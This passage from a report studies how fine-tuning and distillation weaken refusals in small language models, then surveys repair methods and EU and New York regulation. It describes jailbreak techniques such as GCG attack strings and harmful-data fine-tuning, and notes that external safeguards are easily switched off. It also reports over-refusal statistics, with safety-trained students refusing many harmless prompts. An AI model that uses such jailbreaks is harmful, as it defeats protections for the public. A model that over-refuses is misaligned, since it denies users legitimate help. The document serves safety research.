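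Elastic weight consolidation did badly, perhaps because it scores each weight separately. In Springer and colleagues' theory, the dangerous directions are combinations of many weights, which this kind of penalty doesn't account for.

Gradient projection's success also fits that theory. Guo and colleagues chose training examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety at the start of training, but most of the damage remained. Gradient projection checks for conflict at every step, so it can catch training that turns in a dangerous direction later. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

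Alssum and colleagues then made a tenth of the training data openly harmful and added three existing safety methods to the comparison. Across the three tasks, attack success rates were 77% to 87% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% to 5.9% with dark experience replay. They were 5.8% to 7.2% with Bianchi and colleagues' method of mixing in safety examples, and 1.2% to 6.6% with Lisa, which alternates between safety data and the user's data.

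SafeLoRA did much worse, with rates of 24% to 72%. It uses the difference between the weights of a chat model and its raw version to estimate which subspace of the weights affects safety, then projects some of the LoRA updates into that subspace. Its weak result is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to find directions in weight space that affect only safety. SafeLoRA may do better on harmless data, which this comparison didn't cover.

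The paper reports the same three attack success rates for the learning without forgetting method with and without harmful data, which looks like a copying mistake. When a fifth of the maths data was harmful, the rate was 55.6% for learning without forgetting and 3.5% for dark experience replay.

Replay increases over-refusal. In the tests with harmful data, models trained with dark experience replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and those trained with Lisa refused up to 24%, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replay needs little data, though. With 50 saved examples instead of 250, the attack success rate after maths training rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Replay also worked on a small model, Gemma 2B, where it cut the attack success rate from 78.8% to 4.0%. In all these tests, the saved examples came from the same collection as the safety training,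 an advantage most developers wouldn't have.

### Repairing a model afterwards

An organisation that downloads a fine-tuned model can still edit its weights to try to make it safer. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) presents a method called RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned weights. The vector is the difference between the weights of a safe model and an unsafe version of it. For Llama 2, averaged over several kinds of fine-tuning data, RESTA cut the share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 12.2% after LoRA-style training and from 22.2% to 4.3% after full fine-tuning. These improvements after different kinds of training suggest that the weight changes for safety and for a new task can partly coexist.

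Another repair method, SPECTRA, restores only the refusal direction. It comes from *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* and changes certain weight matrices in one layer:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,r\,r^{\top}\Pi W$$

Here $r$ is the starting model's refusal direction, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\Pi$ is a projection that keeps only the output directions most active on harmful prompts. If a harmless prompt produces little activity in those directions, the edit should barely affect the answer. Han and Takahashi's patch has the same form but omits $\Pi$.

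The researchers applied SPECTRA to five public models, three built on Llama 2 7B Chat and two on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair. The jailbreak is GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG jailbreak | Harmful requests from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
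| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The models refused more of the requests from the field, which is encouraging because the method used no medical, legal or financial safety data. But refusal is only one part of domain safety, and more refusals don't make a model's dosing advice more accurate. Scores on professional tests changed by at most 3.3 points.

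"Restoring" overstates some of these results, because four of the five models already refused nearly all plain requests. The comparison also leaves out the original chat models, so it is unclear how much safety the fine-tuning had removed. Wrongful refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with 11 to 19 points for a rival method, SafeMERGE. But the researchers measured this on ordinary Alpaca instructions, which would not reveal whether the medical models now refuse a nurse's question about a toxic dose. They also chose the strength and size of the projection separately for each model, so a new user would have to tune both again.

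SPECTRA's tests also help to locate the damage. In the medical Llama, the edited layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter lower than in the original chat model. Almost none of that drop came from changes to the layer's own weights, so it must have come from earlier layers. The repair supplies the signal that those layers no longer pass on, but does not undo the changes that weakened it. This supports the view that fine-tuning overrides refusals more than it erases them, and is evidence against Guo and colleagues' claim that the final layer is responsible.

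A third approach steers the model while it answers, without changing its weights. In a common version, a safer general model influences the choice of tokens. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found that this can make a specialised model much less accurate. When Qwen3 8B guided the maths model Mathstral 7B, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In most cases Mathstral had found the right answer, but the guidance made it keep writing afterwards and the scoring program picked up a later number. Gan and colleagues therefore adjust the model's activations instead of its tokens. They report safer answers from the maths and coding models, while their medical model, MedGemma 4B, had kept its safety and needed little help.

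### Distilling refusals and the cost to reasoning

Reasoning models such as the R1 students pose a further problem, because training them to refuse can make them worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) gave this loss its name. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in average reasoning score:

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

where $J(\theta_0)$ is the score before safety training and $J(\theta)$ the score after. It is the same kind of forgetting as lost refusals, with the order of the lessons reversed.

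Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, tried to avoid the tax by having R1 write the safety training examples, since its students had already learned to reason from its text. They gave R1 harmful requests with an instruction to look for risks and refuse clearly, and kept 15,000 chains of thought that ended in refusals. They then fine-tuned five R1 students on these for one pass. In the table, the reasoning score is the average of two maths tests, a science test and a coding test.

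| Student | Harmless prompts refused: before | After | Reasoning score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.0% | 72.0% | 40.8 | 38.8 |
| 7B | 8.4% | 88.8% | 59.5 | 58.5 |
| 8B | 6.8% | 35.6% | 55.4 | 54.6 |
| 14B | 4.8% | 23.6% | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| 32B | 4.8% | 18.8% | 71.0 | 69.9 |

On the plain requests in StrongREJECT, the compliance score of all five students fell to zero. On a set of harmful requests from real conversations, they still fully complied with 7–32%, down from 19–50%. The safety tax was small. The paper's averages show almost no tax because they include TruthfulQA, on which every student improved. Over-refusal was the bigger problem. The two smallest students refused most of the 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, although the paper describes the increase in over-refusal as slight. The students probably over-refused because all 15,000 training examples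 ended in a refusal.

Another method, deliberative alignment, gives the teacher written safety policies to reason about, then trains the student on the reasoning without the policies. Pathmanathan and Huang tried it with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers wrote safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also harmed students' general ability. Qwen2.5 14B lost about half of this ability after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

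The students still gave some unsafe answers, often to requests that they refused on other attempts. In these answers, the students' token probabilities and activations were closer to their starting models' than in safe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour survives from the starting model. That is plausible, but safe answers would differ more from the starting model anyway, because they contain the newly learned style of reasoning and refusal.

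Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose among eight answers to each request, picking the one least like the starting model's. On average, this cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% in relative terms. They call the loss of general ability minimal, though scores fell by 8% on school maths and 11% on general knowledge. Writing eight answers also takes about eight times as much computing as writing one, which is a drawback for a small model chosen for its speed.

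In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues designed a version for small models that needs less computation. They first distil safety reasoning into the student, then identify the kinds of jailbreak that fooled it before this training. A second round of training teaches the student to reason about those kinds and answer everything else directly. The table gives attack success rates on a large set of jailbreaks.

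| Student | Before | Refusals only | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The models' scores on three general tests fell by at most 1.2 points. Answers to simple commonsense questions averaged about 30 tokens, compared with more than 300 after deliberative alignment. The jailbreak results somewhat overstate EASE's benefit, because the second round of training drew on the same collection as the test. On another set of jailbreaks, deliberative alignment did slightly better than EASE for the smallest model. None of the general tests measures how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

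Shi and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter teacher worked better than R1, and suggested that small students can't follow a much stronger teacher's reasoning. They compared teachers using only one student and 250 prompts, so Pathmanathan and Huang's broader finding that a teacher's size has no simple relation to how well it works is more reliable.

Fu and colleagues used on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a prompted copy of the student rather than a stronger model. They prompted the copy to be cautious with harmful requests and helpful with others. They compared several ways of teaching this behaviour to Qwen3 0.6B.

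| Source of the safety training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.9% | 1.7% | 51.7 |
| Text from a stronger model | 46.7% | 2.4% | 39.0 |
| Text the model wrote beforehand | 19.0% | 14.8% | 44.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 15.4% | 6.4% | 48.0 |

The average safety tax was 12.7 points with another model's text, 7.4 with the model's own text and 3.7 with on-policy training. This fits the evidence that unfamiliar answers damage a model's earlier training most. The loss varied between tests. Even with on-policy training, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 75.7% to 64.1%, while scores in science and one coding test rose slightly.

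The results also varied between models. After on-policy training, Qwen3 1.7B showed no safety tax on average, but it refused 11.9% of harmless requests, compared with 4.6% when it trained on its own saved text. On-policy training stopped nearly all attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. But against a program that keeps rewriting its request, Qwen3 0.6B failed 33.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the version trained on saved text.

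### How well tested the remedies are

Many of these methods have only their designers' results behind them, and few experiments used professional material. The table covers the experiments described above.

| Method | Smallest model | Tested by another group | Professional data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in refusals | 7B | Yes | Medical exam questions |
| Limiting the first tokens | 7B | No | No |
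| Dark experience replay | 2B | Yes | No |
| RESTA | 7B | No | No |
| SPECTRA | 7B | No | Public medical, legal and financial models |
| RealSafe-R1 | 1.5B | No | No |
| Deliberative alignment | 0.5B | Yes | No |
| EASE | 1.5B | No | No |
| On-policy self-distillation | 0.6B | No | No |

Most of the methods tested on the smallest models are forms of safety distillation, and their designers tested the students without any later training in a professional field. If a hospital fine-tuned such a student on clinical notes, the model could lose its new refusals just as it could lose the old ones. The hospital could do the safety training last instead, but the experiments checked for lost ability only in maths, coding and general knowledge, so the hospital would have to check for itself whether the model had forgotten any medicine.

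## What developers report and what rules require after a model is adapted

The companies that make small models know the most about whether those models kept their safety training, but they also have products to sell. Their claims about rivals' models need even more caution. Laws could require retesting after each change to a model. But the main European Union and New York rules for AI models depend heavily on how much computing the training used, and training a small specialised model uses very little.

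### When a company distils its own model

Large AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum calls this "authorised distillation", a term that also covers distilling an open model whose licence allows it. The Forum uses "adversarial distillation" for distillation by malicious actors, often in breach of the developer's terms.

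A company that distils its own model should find it easier than anyone else to keep the student safe. It can train the student on the teacher's full output probabilities, reuse its original safety data, and repeat the safety training on the finished student. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model but documented no safety training for the students. China Unicom's later repair suggests that at least some of the students' safety weaknesses were avoidable.

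A company's safety score for a finished small model may not show how distillation affected it. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 3% of harmful requests before distillation, 20% afterwards and 4% after a final round of safety training. The final score is enough for a customer who uses the model unchanged, but a hospital that wants to distil its own model needs the score from each stage, because it probably can't repeat the company's final round of safety training.

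Developers can also remove dangerous material before pre-training, as Google DeepMind did to some extent for Gemma 4. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from earlier experiments that this filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering. A model that never learned much about dangerous viruses can't easily explain them, even if later training weakens its refusals. Filtering seems to give less durable protection when developers use it to shape a general tendency, such as refusing harmful requests.

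### Copies made without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. It argued that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) makes the slightly different claim that companies have released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

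Unlike the February claim, which is about what distillation does to a student model, the October claim is about finished products. It could be true even if distillation removed no safety, for instance if a company trained a raw pre-trained model on Claude's answers and added few safeguards before release.

Neither Anthropic's February statement nor the Forum's brief supports the safety claim with measurements of a copied model. The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic reports that the three companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools, and prompts on those subjects would produce few refusals for a student to learn from. The same would be true of a copy made with permission, since two students that start with the same weights and train in the same way on the same answers are equally safe, whether or not the copying was licensed.

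A company can also use a teacher model to add restrictions. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

In its October post, Anthropic accuses Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber skills of leading American models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and reported the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

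This is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse, but weak evidence that distillation is the reason. Showing that would require comparing the model before and after it trained on the copied answers. The comparison with Claude may also reflect more than how often each model refuses, because companies that host their own models often add filters that block harmful requests and answers. A student model can't acquire a separate filter by training on the teacher's text. GLM-5.3 is also a leading general model, so the result is weak evidence about small specialised ones.

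According to ChinaTechNews's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The same report quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Zhipu's account doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's test, because anyone who downloads a model can easily switch off safeguards that run outside it, as Casper and colleagues point out. GLM-5.3 would then have only its trained refusals.

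Outside testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 can carry out complex cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. These results don't confirm Anthropic's figures on safeguards, because following instructions is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests.

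Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February statement also argues that the copying strengthens the case for American export controls on chips. Some critics object to the debate's language. LawAI, for example, argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation because the copier never obtains the model's weights or source code. This objection concerns property and does not address the safety claim.

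Experiments by researchers outside these companies are better evidence on safety. Zhang and colleagues trained student models on o1-mini's answers and found that copying a model's text can weaken the student's safety, depending on which answers are collected and which model the student starts from.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover changes made to such a model by another company. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose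 fines since August 2026.

A common estimate shows how far ordinary fine-tuning is from this threshold. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. Suppose a hospital starts with a model of 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The hospital makes three passes through 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total.

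| Training run or legal threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| EU: usual minimum for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| EU: a third of this starting model's training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The starting model's original training | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| EU: presumed "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
| New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ |

The hospital has used about a millionth of the computing that went into training the original model. To reach a third, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. Distillation on the scale of the R1 students would also fall far short of a third. If R1's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training this model on them twice would take about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.05% of the original computing. That excludes the computing used to generate the examples with R1.

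If a company doesn't know how much computing the original model took to train, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses a systemic risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Reaching even the lower threshold would require fine-tuning the hospital's model on about 700 billion tokens. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

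The amount of computing used to adapt a model is a poor guide to how much safety it has lost. Guo and colleagues undid most of Llama 3.1's refusals with 100 harmless examples, which takes even less computing than the hospital's run. The rule achieves the Commission's stated aim of letting companies build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden, but it was not designed to find models with weakened refusals.

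Crossing the threshold wouldn't normally lead to a safety test. The new provider's duties cover only the modification and, according to the European Commission, consist of documenting the changes and the new training data. The Act requires providers to evaluate a model for dangers only if it poses a systemic risk, which the Commission presumes above 10²⁵ training operations.

Some small starting models fall outside these rules. The guidelines list eight example models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained using 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The smallest training figure is below the usual minimum for a general-purpose model. A model above the minimum can also be exempt if it is too narrow to count as general.

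Under another exemption, the provider of a free, open-source model may not have to give downstream companies documentation of the model's abilities and limitations, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A clinic that adapts such a model might therefore have no official account of the original's safety to compare with its own version.

The rules differ when a company adapts its own model. The European Commission (2025) counts everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation as one such technique. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life. This duty could cover a small version that used very little computing of its own. The duty is less clear if the student model had its own large pre-training run, which might make it a separate model.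 Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the one-third threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider.

### New York's dropped distillation clause

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, explicitly covered distillation. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a "frontier model" could be a very large model or a smaller one distilled from it with similar capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version no longer covers models just because a developer distilled them from a frontier model.

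Under the new definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a model qualifies only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The definition closely follows California's law, which took effect in January 2026. The hospital's starting model would need about 140 times as much training compute to qualify. A company's small model can now fall outside the New York law even if the law covers its teacher, whereas the EU may treat the two as one model.

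The change probably makes little difference to hospitals and law firms. The original Act's main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on others' models, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

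The law would also not cover most of the harm that a specialised model is likely to do. Its risk assessments deal with catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve conduct such as expert help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. If a medical model recommended a fatal dose to one patient, the incident would not meet this definition.

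### Rules that depend on the model's use

For small specialised models, the most relevant part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. This category depends on what a system does, so it can include small models. A company that modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become the new provider and have to meet new requirements, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a European research centre on regulation. CERRE adds that the original provider, even if it doesn't work in high-risk areas itself, may then have to support that company.

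A bank that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets a loan could therefore take on duties that it would not have under the one-third rule. It probably wouldn't take on those duties if it used the same model only to summarise meetings, even if fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals just as much. Software for diagnosing or treating patients may also count as a medical device, which is subject to separate rules on changes.

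The boundaries of the high-risk category are still moving. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on it in May 2026 and that amendments simplifying the AI Act became applicable on 27 July. (The firm dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own page has 18 July 2025, so this is probably a slip.)

Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains, in which several organisations change a model in turn, make it difficult to decide who is accountable for harm. For example, one company might release a chat model, a volunteer fine-tune it on medical questions, a software firm compress it and a clinic install it. Each change could weaken the model's safety, but none would come near the one-third threshold.

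Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation of the original model doesn't carry over to modified versions, and that nothing ensures anyone tests those versions before use. Most of their evidence concerns people who remove safeguards on purpose. The experiments with harmless data support a weaker claim. Some models kept their refusals after fine-tuning, so the original evaluation may still be roughly right, but an organisation can't know without testing its own version.

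They propose restricting who can obtain a model according to its abilities, independence, purpose and field of use. Small models for education would stay open to everyone. But a model intended for operational use in financial markets would go into the most restricted tier whatever its size, and the public couldn't download its weights. Medicine isn't on their list of high-consequence fields. The scheme would also test models mainly for dangerous abilities and for safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, and a hospital couldn't learn from either test whether its model still gives safe advice about doses.
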